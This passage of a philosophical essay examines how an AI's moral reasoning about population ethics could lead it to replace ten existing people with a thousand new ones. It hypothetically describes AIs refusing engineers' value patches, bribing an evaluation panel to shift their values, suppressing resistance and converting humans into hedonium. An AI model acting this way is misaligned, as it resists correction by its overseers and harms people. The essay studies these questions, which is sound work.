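The AI can't keep all of these judgments. If Amy is born with a welfare of 1 instead of Bobby with 100, the outcome is worse according to the child judgment, although it is worse for nobody. The table compares three ways to resolve the conflict. The mixed view ranks populations by a critical-level view with a high threshold, which blocks the Repugnant Conclusion, and separately bans replacing people.

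| View | What the AI gives up | Weight given up |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-list view | The child judgment | 4 |
| Mixed view with a ban on replacement | Worse for someone, simplicity | 3 + w |
| Total view | No replacement, worse for someone, no Repugnant Conclusion | 5 + 3 + 3 = 11 |

The AI gives up the least with the fixed-list view if w is above 1, and with the mixed view if w is below 1. Either way, it chooses Keep. It gives up less with the total view than with either of the others only if the child judgment weighs more than 11 and w is more than 8. For example, if the child judgment weighed 12 and simplicity 9, the AI would give up 11 with the total view and 12 with either of the others, so it would choose Replace.

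Even this result depends on leaving out a fourth candidate, the critical-level view without the ban. With a threshold of 30, this view implies that the ten should not be replaced with a thousand people at 20, but should be replaced with a thousand at 40. Adopting it means giving up "no replacement" and "worse for someone", which together weigh 8. The total view requires giving up both and also accepting the Repugnant Conclusion, which adds 3 however much the child judgment and simplicity weigh. An AI would prefer the total view only if it had a further commitment, weighing more than 3, that the critical-level view violates. One possibility is the commitment that adding happy people never makes things worse.

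The AI would also have to specify its commitments before it could weigh them. If "no replacement" protects everyone who will ever live, the fixed-list view violates it too, because that view permits replacing later people once the ten have died. The commitments that the fixed-list view violates then have a total weight of 9 instead of 4. If the other weights stay the same, the mixed view is best when w is below 5, and the critical-level view is best when w is above 5.

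The answer now depends on where the weights come from. Petersen gives the example of Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist who had to choose between staying at Columbia and moving to Harvard. In Petersen's simplified version, Harvard scores 7 for research, 8 for comfort and 4 for culture, and Columbia scores 5, 6 and 9. If the weights are 5, 3 and 2, Harvard wins by 67 to 61. If they are 3, 3 and 4, Columbia wins by 69 to 61. Petersen doesn't think the choice of weights is arbitrary, since we worry about such decisions precisely because some mixtures seem better for us than others. But Raiffa could at least choose a university provisionally and see how well he slept, which he did for a week. An AI that had chosen Replace could not go back to the ten if its weights turned out to be wrong.

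Philosophers also disagree about how much weight an agent's starting judgments deserve. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Catherine Elgin gives them a presumption in their favour, so that a theory can't become coherent just by ignoring inconvenient evidence. Michael DePaul allows something closer to a religious conversion, in which a person ends up with moral beliefs unconnected to the old ones. An AI that followed Elgin would give extra weight to whatever it already believed, so the total view would be harder to reach if it began by caring about existing people. An AI that followed DePaul could switch to the total view all at once, but it could also switch to some other view.

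*Why should ethical anti-realists do ethics?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a related worry about defining moral truth as whatever one would accept after reflection. If nothing outside reflection constrains it, a person could end up accepting "maximize bricks!", and by that definition it would be the right answer.

Computer models support part of this worry. DebateLab@KIT's *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* summarises a formal model by Beisbart, Betz and Brun, in which an agent alternately adjusts its commitments and its theory, trying to stay faithful to its commitments, account for them and keep its theory systematic. The process always stops, but agents in a community may stop in different places. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) modelled a community whose members were each guaranteed to reach equilibrium, and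 found it surprisingly difficult for them to converge on a small number of equilibria. Two AIs that reflected equally well could therefore disagree about Keep and Replace, though we can't tell from the model how often real ones would.

### Explaining an intuition away

An AI might change how much weight it gives a judgment after learning why it holds that judgment. A debunking argument is an argument that we should trust a belief less because we can explain why we hold it without assuming it's true. Suppose a man thinks his neighbour is a thief, then learns that a hypnotist planted the idea. The neighbour might still be a thief, but the man has lost his reason for thinking so.

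The philosopher Sharon Street made an argument of this kind in her 2006 paper "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value". Natural selection shaped our values by favouring attitudes that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. If moral truths exist independently of what anyone values, it would be a remarkable coincidence if those attitudes matched them.

A supporter of the total view could make a similar argument against person-affecting intuitions. Our ancestors needed to protect their living companions and had little reason to care about people who might exist in a thousand years. This would explain why replacement seems wrong to us, whether or not it is. Our dislike of the Repugnant Conclusion might come from being unable to imagine the difference between a million lives and a trillion. An AI could have a more direct reason to suspect its own values. The people who built it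 already existed and would all lose from being replaced, so they, like all living humans, don't meet Rawls's condition of having nothing to gain or lose from the answer.

Suppose these arguments reduce "no replacement", "worse for someone" and "no Repugnant Conclusion" to a weight of 1 each, and leave the child judgment at 4. The total view now gives up 3, which is less than the fixed-list view gives up, and less than the mixed view if w is above 2. This is probably the best case for expecting reflection to lead an AI away from person-affecting values. But the critical-level view still gives up only 2, so the AI would prefer the total view only if it gave a weight above 1 to the commitment that adding happy people never makes things worse.

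The child judgment is open to debunking too. People who compare Amy with Bobby may be imagining one child whose life could go well or badly, and objecting to harm to that child. If correcting this mistake reduced the weight to 1, the fixed-list view would give up only 1. An AI might also decide that people like simple principles because their memories are limited, and that it doesn't share the limitation. Lowering w for that reason would help the mixed view. If evolution undermines all our values equally, every weight shrinks by the same proportion and the order of the views stays the same. For instance, if the original weights are halved, the fixed-list view gives up 2 and the total view gives up 5.5.

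So a debunking argument has to be selective to favour the total view. Supporters of the total view can reply that natural selection would hardly have favoured concern for strangers in the distant future, so this concern more likely comes from reasoning. That is a serious point, but people could also have acquired the concern by extending attitudes that evolved for friends and family. And an AI that doesn't believe in moral truths independent of its values can accept an explanation of where its values came from and still keep them, just as most parents know that evolution explains why they love their children and don't love them any less.

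### Coherent Caligula and the man who ignores Tuesdays

Christine Korsgaard is a leading defender of the Kantian idea that anyone who reasons coherently about what to do must end up acting morally. If this is right, and intelligence requires coherence, every superintelligence would be ethical and Petersen wouldn't need his argument about predecessors. In his reply to Korsgaard, *Morality as consistency in living*, Gibbard (1999) pointed out that we can imagine a thoroughly coherent Caligula who wants to maximise suffering. Petersen takes this example seriously, so he doesn't rely on coherence alone.

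Street makes a stronger claim than Gibbard's point requires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics*, she holds that what people have reason to do depends on the values they happen to start with, so an ideally coherent Caligula would have reason to torture people for fun. If the same is true of AIs, a coherent fixed-list AI has no reason to count the thousand, and a coherent total-view AI has no reason to spare the ten.

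James Lenman and Dale Dorsey go further in criticizing Caligula. Lenman holds that people justify their values by deliberating with one another, in a community whose commitments must hold together over time, and he describes Caligula's problem as political collapse rather than a failure of reflection. Dorsey says that someone like Caligula undermines our shared understanding of ourselves as socially productive beings. Lenman's approach would probably protect the ten, since they could take part in the deliberation and the thousand could not. Dorsey's relies on a shared human nature, which an AI might lack.

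Parfit's example of a man with future Tuesday indifference raises a different kind of challenge. A supporter of the total view could say that ignoring people because they don't exist yet is just as arbitrary as ignoring pain because it will happen on a Tuesday.

Street defended the man in a 2009 paper by imagining his life in more detail. As Petersen reports, she first describes Hortense, who books painful operations for Tuesdays to save a little on anaesthetic. Hortense knows she will be horrified on Tuesday and cancel, so she may have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. Street calls her a person at war with herself. Petersen adds that Hortense seems to change her final goal twice a week, which goes against Bostrom's advice about preserving goals. The presentist AI is in much the same position when it locks resources away tonight because it expects that it would otherwise give them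 to the five newcomers tomorrow.

Street's other character, Indy, is coherent. On Tuesdays he still feels pain, but with the detachment of a Buddhist monk, so it doesn't distress him. In *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, Chappell (2009) replies that Indy isn't really indifferent to Tuesdays, because he avoids distress and his odd constitution spares him from it that day. Locked in a dungeon, he could tell it was Tuesday from how calm he felt. Chappell offers him a choice between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday, produced by a machine that can make him believe it is Wednesday. If Indy picks the moderate suffering, he cared about Tuesdays all along. If he picks the intense suffering, he seems as irrational as Parfit's man.

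The same kind of test helps distinguish two kinds of person-affecting AI. The five newcomers will exist whatever the AI does and can suffer just as much as the ten, so the groups differ mainly in when they start to exist. An AI that would let the five suffer terribly tomorrow to spare the ten a mild headache looks a lot like someone who ignores Tuesdays. But an AI that helps the five and still sees no reason to create the thousand isn't basing that distinction on when people exist, because neglecting the five would make them worse off, while not creating the thousand would make nobody worse off.

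The comparison with Tuesdays is therefore a strong objection to a list that excludes people only because they haven't been born yet, but a weak one to Narveson's view that creating people doesn't benefit them. Even so, it might not persuade a fixed-list AI. Chappell says only that real Tuesday indifference seems intuitively irrational, and an AI without that intuition could ignore the five without contradicting itself.

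## An agent uncertain between person-affecting and total views

An AI could act on the goal "benefit people" without first settling what it means. It could treat the fixed-list view and the total view as rival hypotheses about that goal, give each a probability, and choose the option that scores best on average. Such an AI might choose Keep for years and then switch to Replace without any change in its underlying values.

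Daniel Dewey proposed an agent of this kind in a 2011 paper, "Learning What to Value". As *Value learning*, a page on the forum LessWrong, explains, he wanted to replace the single utility function with a pool of possible ones and a rule that gives each a probability in light of what the agent has done and observed. The agent then maximises

Value(action) = Σₕ P(h | action) × Σᵤ P(u | h) × u(h)

Here h is a complete history of actions and observations, and u is a utility function from the pool. For each possible history, the agent works out how probable each function would be given that history, then averages the functions' scores, weighted by those probabilities.

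### What a value learner protects

Suppose the AI has 2% credence in the total view and 98% in the fixed-list view, and measures welfare on the same scale for both. It expects conclusive evidence tomorrow, before it has to choose between Keep and Replace. If it waits, its expected value is 0.02 × 20,000 + 0.98 × 500 = 890. A patch that locked in the fixed-list view would reduce this to 500, because the AI would always choose Keep. A patch that locked in the total view would reduce it to 0.02 × 20,000 = 400. The AI therefore refuses both patches. In this case, goal preservation means keeping its rule for learning, P(u | h), while letting its opinion about the ten people change.

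The evidence is worth 390 to the AI, the difference between 890 and the 500 it could get by acting now. London and Mohseni (2025) prove a general result of this type in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, showing that under broad conditions, pausing to refine your values before you act has strictly positive expected utility.

A value learner resembles the hedonistic agent, since both judge an action by the utility function they will have afterwards. *Value learners and wireheading*, a LessWrong post, explains that they differ because the learner's rule specifies in advance which observations may change the function, so physically rewriting the function doesn't count as learning. But the problem would return if the rule treated a panel's verdict as conclusive however the AI obtained it. The AI could then bribe the panel to endorse the total view and expect a utility of 20,000 instead of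 890.

Armstrong (2015) discusses this danger in *Motivated Value Selection*. An agent's existing values can affect how willing it is to learn new ones and whether it manipulates the learning process. He argues that the problem is fully solvable for agents that use probability distributions over utility functions. Under a sound rule, a verdict the AI got by manipulating the process carries no information, so its credence in the total view stays at 2%.

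### How a small credence can decide

If no more evidence is coming, the AI has to act on the credences it has. One rule is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord discuss in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). An option's choiceworthiness on a theory is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that theory is true. The AI multiplies an option's choiceworthiness on each theory by its credence in that theory, adds up the results, and chooses the option with the highest total.

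Let p be the AI's credence in the total view, with the rest in the fixed-list view. Keep has an expected score of 500 because it scores 500 on both views. Replace has an expected score of 20,000p, which is higher once p exceeds 2.5%. With a million newcomers instead of a thousand, the threshold falls to 0.0025%, or one in 40,000. If a persuasive article raised the AI's credence in the total view from 2% to 3%, the AI would choose Replace and end ten lives, even though it was still 97% sure that only those lives mattered.

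*Moral Uncertainty about Population Axiology* (Greaves and Ord, 2017) shows how general this effect is. The paper considers an agent that divides its credence among the total view, the average view, two views on which extra people have diminishing value, and two person-affecting views. The agent faces three separate choices, which are whether to add one person to a population, whether to reduce the risk of extinction, and whether to settle other planets. In each case, if enough people are at stake, the option the total view favors has the highest expected value. This holds for any nonzero credence in the total view.

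In the first case, adding someone at 20 to ten people at 50 is a gain of 20 on the total view and a loss of about 2.7 on the average view. If we add the same person to a billion people at 50, the gain is still 20, but the loss is only 0.00000003. Both additions are neutral on the person-affecting views. In the other two cases, the loss to existing people is an objection on some views, but that objection has a fixed limit, while support from the total view grows with the number of future people.

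Greaves and Ord also estimate whether real populations are large enough. They assume that humanity can expect another million years with 7 billion new people per century, and that the present generation could lower the risk of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000 if everyone gave up 0.1% of their lifetime welfare. The total view favours this sacrifice 99 times as strongly as a person-affecting view opposes it, so a credence of about 1% in the total view is enough to support it.

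The result assumes that each theory quantifies how much better one outcome is than another and ranks all outcomes without gaps or cycles, so it does not cover an AI with some credence in the incomparability repair. It also assumes that the value of an outcome does not depend on which outcome is actual, and that value can be compared across theories in a way that stays the same as the population grows. Finally, it assumes that no theory opposes the total view by an amount that also grows without limit.

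Critical-level views can violate the last assumption, as Greaves and Ord acknowledge. Together, the total view and critical-level views act like a single critical-level view whose threshold is the average of their thresholds, weighted by credence, with the total view's threshold set at zero. Suppose the AI has 10% credence in the total view, 20% in a critical-level view with a threshold of 30, and 70% in the fixed-list view. The combined threshold is 20, so newcomers with a welfare of 20 add no value, and the AI chooses Keep whether there are a thousand of them or a million. With slightly more credence in the critical-level view, extra newcomers would make Replace worse.

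Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, adds that asymmetric views, on which creating bad lives makes things worse but creating good lives does not make things better, are unbounded too. If one newcomer in a hundred had a welfare of −50, doubling the number of newcomers would double both the negative value of the bad lives on the asymmetric view and the positive value of all the new lives on the total view. In very large populations, the result would no longer depend on the number of people, but on the agent's credences in the two views.

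Many people will see a 2.5% threshold for killing ten people as an objection to the whole method. Philosophers call a result fanatical when a theory with very low credence determines the decision because the stakes would be enormous if it were true. Greaves and Ord agree that this is sometimes a good objection. A tiny credence that it is wonderful to set cats on fire shouldn't decide what anyone does. But people sensibly insure their homes against fires with well under a 1% chance of happening, and Greaves and Ord think their cases are more like insurance. They argue that an honest enquirer should probably have at least 1% credence in the total or critical-level views, and that in their cases these views override only mild preferences.

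That defence doesn't extend to the replacement choice. At 1% credence in the total view, Replace ranks higher once there are more than 2,500 newcomers, yet most people have more than a mild preference against killing the ten.

### Putting the views on one scale

The 2.5% figure assumes that a unit of welfare for one of the ten has the same value on both views. Greaves and Ord find this natural, because the views agree about what is valuable and disagree only about whose welfare counts. The total and average views have less in common. Four people with a welfare of 50 each have a total of 200, and sixteen people with 25 each have 400. An agent with equal credence in the two views might prefer the sixteen, since a gain of 200 in the total outweighs a loss of 25 in the average. But multiplying all the average view's scores by a million would reverse the agent's decision without changing that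 view's ranking. Broome thinks most theories of value are incomparable for this reason.

Ted Lockhart's solution is to give every theory's best option in a choice the same score, and every theory's worst option the same lower score. In the replacement choice, the better option under each view scores 1 and the other scores 0. Keep then has an expected score of 1 − p and Replace has p, so the threshold is 50% however many newcomers there are. But the AI can no longer take account of how much is at stake. With 51% credence in the fixed-list view, it would spare one of the ten a headache rather than create a million happy people.

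In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord raise another objection to rescaling theories separately for each choice. They show that every statistical method of doing so can recommend A over B, B over C and C over A in three successive choices. Even if each of its candidate theories were consistent, an AI could therefore choose in a circle. They prefer to rescale each theory once, across all the options the agent might face.

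Scaling theories so that their best and worst scores match can give some theories too much influence. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues imagine Sophie, who has 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose worst outcome is ten billion lives of agony. If the two theories' worst outcomes count as equally bad, Sophie is not allowed to lie to a murderer at the door to save her family. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose matching the variance instead, which is the average squared distance of a theory's scores from their mean.

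Suppose the AI might face any of ten equally likely options. Five leave the ten people alive at 50 each, four replace them with ten other people at 50 each, and the last is Replace. On the fixed-list view, five options score 500 and five score 0, so the standard deviation is 250. On the total view, nine score 500 and one scores 20,000, so the standard deviation is 5,850. The gap between Keep and Replace is 2 standard deviations on the fixed-list view and about 3.3 on the total view, so Replace wins once p exceeds 37.5%. The total view has extra influence here because it scores the other nine options equally.

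Matching variances is meant to give theories equal influence when the agent has equal credence in them. A critic could reply that theories, unlike people, can't be treated unfairly, and that if a choice matters little according to a theory, we should represent it that way. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether equal influence is relevant to how theories really compare. They also admit that an agent will often have little idea how its possible options are distributed, and in this example the 37.5% depends entirely on the list of ten.

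### Delegates, bargains and priorities

Bostrom and Ord suggested imagining a moral parliament, in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it. Delegates can trade votes, conceding issues that matter little under their theory to win those that matter most. With 10% credence in the total view, ten of a hundred delegates would support Replace, and they would lose the vote. But if the AI could also create a thousand people elsewhere without making the ten existing people worse off, the other ninety delegates would have no reason to object, so the ten would live and the thousand would be created.

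Nash's theory of bargaining gives a more exact version. In it, the parties reach the deal that maximises the product of their gains over having no deal, and we can weight each party by raising its gain to the power of the AI's credence in it. Suppose the AI can give a share s of its resources to the ten, who get 500s units of welfare, and the rest to newcomers, who get 20,000(1 − s). If each view gets its worst result when there is no deal, the gains are 500s for the fixed-list view and 19,500(1 − s) for the total view, and the best share is s = 1 − p, where p is the AI's credence in the total view. If p is 10%, the ten keep 90% of the resources and have 45 units each, and there are 100 newcomers with 20 units each. Maximising expected choiceworthiness on the shared scale would instead give the newcomers everything.

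Multiplying one view's scores by a million doesn't change this bargain. The result depends on what happens without a deal. If the fallback is Keep, no bargain can improve on it by the fixed-list view's scores, so the ten keep all the resources. Eckersley objects that parliaments and similar schemes all have some version of the exchange-rate problem and are all still subject to the impossibility theorems.

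Designers could avoid exchange rates by ranking the theories, so that a lower-ranked theory matters only when the higher-ranked ones are tied. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) uses such a ranking in a formal system for planning under conflicting moral theories. If the fixed-list view comes first, the AI chooses Keep no matter how many newcomers there would be. This protects the ten, but it also lets one person's headache outweigh a million lives. If both theories have the same rank, the system needs another method to choose between them.

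### What could count as evidence

Dewey's learner can only come to favor a view that is in its pool of candidate utility functions. If the designers leave out the total view or give it a probability of zero, no observation will lead the learner to it. Arguments that person-affecting rankings are circular also do little to change the learner's probabilities. A utility function can't produce a circular ranking, so every candidate in the pool, including the fixed-list view, already avoids that problem.

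The learning rule determines what else counts as evidence. If the rule equates the right utility function with what people approve of, then choices and surveys are evidence. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a similar approach, using people's comparisons to infer how well options fit each value and treating an agent's choices as examples of that agent's own value system. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that an AI could also infer some human values from other values. If a woman loves her family and so saves money for grandchildren she doesn't yet have, an AI could infer that she would care about them once they existed, but it would have much less reason to think she wants a thousand extra strangers to exist.

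Eckersley worries that learning from people in this way may already be biased towards person-affecting views, because it pools the preferences of people who exist and could let them dictate to future people. Existing people can care about future generations, so the bias isn't inevitable, but the thousand can't be surveyed about their own preferences.

*Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026) uses credences to represent the proportion of people who support each theory. An AI that did this could still choose an option almost everyone rejects. If 3% of people supported the total view and everyone else supported the fixed-list view, an AI that combined the two theories on a shared welfare scale would score Replace at 600 and Keep at 500. If asked about the two options instead of the two theories, 97% of people would presumably choose Keep.

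Szabo and Modgil want an AI to adjust its credences to the situation. In their example, a firefighting robot in a blockaded country can save either a hospital's insulin or an unconscious patient. The robot doesn't have the time or computing power to predict how many people will need the insulin, so Szabo and Modgil divide its credence in utilitarianism by ten for that option, then rescale the credences to add up to 1. If our AI did the same for Replace, because it couldn't reliably predict a thousand lives, a 10% credence in the total view would fall to about 1.1% and Replace would score only about 220. The threshold would rise from 2.5% to about 20%.

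Oddly, the method can lead an AI to choose an option that all its theories rank lower, as Szabo and Modgil prove. In one version of the example, the robot saves the patient although both its theories favour the insulin. Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in every subgroup reverses when the groups are combined, and don't think it is necessarily a flaw. It seems simpler, though, to leave the credences alone and lower the estimate of how much welfare the newcomers will have. The AI would then never choose an option that all its theories ranked lower.

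If the learning rule is meant to find moral truth, people's approval matters only as evidence of that truth. Suppose the AI has 10% credence in the total view and learns that nearly everyone thinks replacement is wrong. If people would be four times as likely to think so if the total view were false, its credence falls to about 2.7%, still just enough for Replace. If evolution would have given people this intuition whichever view was true, its credence stays at 10%. No experiment can measure these likelihoods, so the designers would have to build in assumptions about them. An AI might also consider expert opinion, much as Greaves and Ord base their figure of 1% on the state of the philosophical debate. If it had more confidence than they do in the total view's defenders, reading the philosophical literature could be enough to raise its credence above 2.5%.

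### Eckersley's uncertainty theorems

Eckersley argues that AI systems making high-stakes decisions shouldn't have a single objective function that ranks every outcome. Any such function violates at least one of the conditions in theorems like Arrhenius's, and people don't agree on which violation is acceptable, so he thinks building one in would be irresponsible. Learning the function from people doesn't help if the result is still a complete ranking.

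He proves how much uncertainty an AI needs to avoid this. The impossibility theorems he has in mind list outcomes in a circle and require each outcome to be at least as good as the one before. If an AI may leave some pairs unranked, it must leave at least two steps of the circle unranked. If it were sure of every step but one, transitivity would settle the last step in the opposite direction to the one required.

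The second theorem applies to an AI that assigns probabilities to complete rankings. Every complete ranking breaks at least one step in a circle of n steps, so the probabilities of breaking each step add up to at least 1. At least one step therefore has at least a 1/n chance of being broken, which is 25% for a circle of four steps.

Neither theorem determines how an uncertain AI should act. Eckersley's suggestions include doing nothing, choosing at random and asking for human supervision, and he admits that none of his options is ideal. Under one of his rules, the AI takes the action most likely to be best if that action leads by a large enough margin, and otherwise asks people. If the required margin is 20 percentage points, an AI with 10% credence in the total view leaves the ten alone, because Keep leads by 80 points. At 45% credence, Keep leads by only 10 points, so the AI asks. Like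 Lockhart's rule, this one ignores the size of the stakes.

An AI can also be uncertain about its values and still have no doubt about what to do. If Dewey's learner expects no more evidence, its average of the two views is a utility function that assigns 500 to Keep and 20,000p to Replace. That function ranks every outcome, which Eckersley wanted to avoid.

This is a problem for one of his two unproved conjectures, that powerful agents with uncertain objectives will try to disable others only if those others probably threaten a wide range of objectives. At 3% credence in the total view, an AI that maximises expected choiceworthiness prefers Replace by 600 to 500. It would therefore have a reason to stop the ten from resisting, even though they threaten only the objective of a view it thinks is almost certainly false.

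## An agent that aims at whatever is morally right

Dewey's learner can only weigh the theories its designers gave it. An AI could instead have a single final goal, to do what is morally right, and treat every theory of what that is as provisional. Suppose such an AI currently believes the fixed-list view. It protects the ten people because it thinks morality requires it. If it became convinced that another view was correct, it would act on that view instead, and its final goal would stay the same. Similarly, a doctor who wants to cure her patient switches drugs when a trial shows that another one works better.

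For this AI, moving to the total view would be a change of belief. Goal preservation gives it a reason to keep wanting to do what is right, which in turn gives it a reason to correct its moral theory, so the two predictions about AI values no longer conflict. It would consider an argument for the total view, but it would still refuse the engineer's patch, which would install the view without giving any evidence for it.

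An AI that cares directly about the ten could find no fault in the same argument and still protect them. Similarly, a father might agree that morality requires him to give his kidney to a stranger who would benefit more, and give it to his daughter anyway. Philosophers say that the first AI cares about the good *de dicto*, meaning whatever turns out to be good, and that the second cares about it *de re*, meaning particular things that may or may not be morally best. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) gives the example of an environmentalist who wants to preserve nature and doesn't much care whether some other aim is morally superior.

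The two AIs could behave identically until someone gave them a good argument for Replace. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors once asked the mathematician Olle Häggström why a superintelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't work out that preserving ecosystems is a better goal, and switch. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström recounts answering that an AI that switched in this way never had paperclips as its final goal. It wanted to make paperclips only until it found something worthier by a more fundamental measure. By the same reasoning, if an argument alone led an AI to stop protecting the ten, protecting them had never been its final goal.

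### Moral rightness and moral permissibility

Bostrom has considered building the first kind of AI deliberately. *Superintelligence* (2020), a reader's summary of a chapter of his 2014 book of the same name, describes a proposal he calls moral rightness. The AI's goal would be to do what is morally right, and it would use its superior reasoning to find out what that is. If it couldn't establish any suitable moral truths, it would either follow humanity's idealised wishes (coherent extrapolated volition) or shut itself down.

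Bostrom's second proposal, moral permissibility, is less demanding for the people who would live with the result. The AI would rule out everything morally impermissible and then choose the remaining option that best fit humanity's idealised wishes.

The total view is a claim about which outcome is better, so it does not alone determine what either AI would do. Someone can believe that Replace is the better outcome and that killing ten people to bring it about is wrong. In the table, humanity's idealised wishes are assumed to favour Keep.

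| If the moral truth is | Moral rightness | Moral permissibility |
|---|---|---|
| The total view, with a duty to produce the best outcome | Replace | Replace |
| The total view, with the best outcome admirable but optional | Replace, if "right" means "best" | Keep |
| The total view, with a ban on killing people to create others | Keep | Keep |
| A person-affecting view that favours the ten | Keep | Keep |
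| Nothing, because there are no moral truths | Follow human wishes or shut down | Shut down |

As Häggström explains, if hedonistic utilitarianism were true, a superintelligence would have strong moral reasons to turn as much matter as possible into hedonium, the arrangement of matter that yields the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains yield far less, so they would be converted too, and everyone would die. Bostrom takes this possibility seriously and suggests a compromise in which we keep the Milky Way and let the AI convert the other hundred billion galaxies.

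An AI with a duty to produce the best outcome would not offer this compromise itself. Suppose it could spare the ten by creating 970 new people instead of 1,000. Total welfare would be 500 + 19,400 = 19,900, which is 100 less than under Replace, so the AI would kill ten people to raise it by about half a percent. Designers who wanted a preserve would have to build it in, knowing that it would make the outcome slightly worse on the total view.

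### Whether intelligence would supply the aim

If every highly intelligent agent came to care about what is right, designers wouldn't need to choose between these two kinds of AI. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) argues that the usual case for existential risk from AI leaves out this possibility because it uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that a superintelligence would escape human control assumes general intelligence, like ours but greater. But the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal.

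Müller and Cannon give the example of a superintelligent system that plays Go. On the usual account, it can think beyond the game and realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. They ask why it couldn't also realise that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to decide which battles are worth fighting. They think a system that can reason broadly enough to be dangerous should also be able to question its goal, and that any line between the two kinds of reasoning is arbitrary.

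Häggström replies that a superintelligent Go player could consider all these thoughts, but that this doesn't mean it could conclude they are true. A more intelligent agent, for example, is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, the system would be right to conclude that killing all humans has no negative utility when the number of wins stays the same. If the phrase means less pleasure and more suffering in the world, the system can agree that the killing has negative utility and still care only about Go. A fixed-list AI could likewise agree that Replace contains 20,000 units of welfare and choose Keep anyway.

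Häggström admits that his reasoning is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible. The assumption would fail if moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them compelled an agent to act on them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order and is sceptical of it.

The online post *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* defends a weaker version of the combination. It argues that if there are moral truths, more intelligent agents will tend to know more of them, as they tend to know more about everything else. It also holds that believing something is wrong gives an agent a reason and a motive not to do it, and concludes that superintelligent agents are likely to be moral. The post argues against Armstrong's claim, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, that high intelligence places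 extremely little constraint on an agent's final goals. It concedes that its argument doesn't rule out that some possible design is a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser.

One commenter objects that the steps describe tendencies that may be weak, so an AI could be capable of disempowering humanity long before it could work out ethics. Another points out that believing some privileged moral system forbids an act is different from believing the act is wrong, and that neither is the same as deciding not to do it. *Against Coercion* (2026) claims, more cautiously, that if moral realism is true and an AI is a genuine moral agent, it will align with the true values whatever its designers want. But it says there is only "a decent chance" that humans and AI will agree, because nobody knows exactly how to discover those values.

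Dung focuses on whether moral beliefs would motivate an AI. He allows that a superintelligence might answer moral questions better than anyone else, and write excellent ethics papers, without wanting to act on its answers. Strong moral internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something has some motivation to do it. Dung argues that this is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgment. If an AI says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, internalists will conclude that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but their view doesn't make such an AI any less dangerous.

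Internalism is also a minority view. Dung reports that in the 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, about 65% of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true figure is probably lower.

The best evidence for Müller and Cannon's view is that people sometimes reflect on their goals and change them. Dung answers that an AI's final goals may be more like our drives to eat and breathe, which we don't revise. He adds that developers can use reinforcement learning to train a system to excel at almost any reward function, however silly. A simpler answer is that most people already want to be good to some extent. An argument can change their goals because they have this desire, so such changes don't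 show that intelligence produces it.

Armstrong adds that anyone who thinks a goal is incompatible with high intelligence must believe that no training process or course of evolution could produce a highly capable agent with that goal. This is hard to believe about the goal of caring for ten particular people, since many capable humans care mainly about their family and friends. So whether an AI aims at what is right probably depends on how its developers train it.

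### Whether moral inquiry would end at the total view

Suppose developers succeed in giving an AI this aim, and there are moral truths for it to find. The strongest case that it would arrive at the total view combines two arguments. The first relies on Sidgwick's principle that, from the point of view of the universe, one individual's good matters no more than another's. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend this principle. They think careful reasoning supports it, and that debunking arguments undermine it less than they undermine our partiality towards ourselves and our families. An AI that accepted it could no longer favour the ten just because they were on its list. But the principle doesn't imply that anyone loses out if the thousand never exist.

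Michael Huemer's "In Defence of Repugnance" (2008) offers a way to cross that gap, using transitivity and two further principles. The first is that an outcome improves if everyone in it becomes better off and new people with worthwhile lives join them. The second is that, if two outcomes contain the same people, the one with a higher total, a higher average and a more equal distribution of welfare is better.

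Huemer uses these principles to defend the Repugnant Conclusion, but they also seem to favour Replace. The first step, as in Parfit's mere addition paradox, is to raise the ten from 50 units to 51 and add a thousand people at 1. By the first principle, this is better than Keep. If the ten who die are assigned 0, moving from this middle outcome to Replace raises the total from 1,510 to 20,000 and the average from about 1.5 to 19.8. Welfare also becomes more equal, with the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, falling from 0.33 to 0.01. So Replace is better than the middle outcome, which is better than Keep.

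This argument challenges the critical-level view, the total view's closest rival when the AI was trying to give up as little as possible. With a threshold of 30, the middle outcome scores 510 − 29,000 = −28,490. The view therefore implies that things get much worse when ten people gain and a thousand others come into existence with lives they are glad to have.

A defender of the ten could attack the second step. It leaves the ten with nothing, which is worse than anyone's position in the middle outcome, so people who give priority to the worst off can reject the step even though it lowers the Gini coefficient. Huemer's principles also compare outcomes only by welfare, so an AI could accept them and still conclude that it is wrong to kill ten people for a better outcome.

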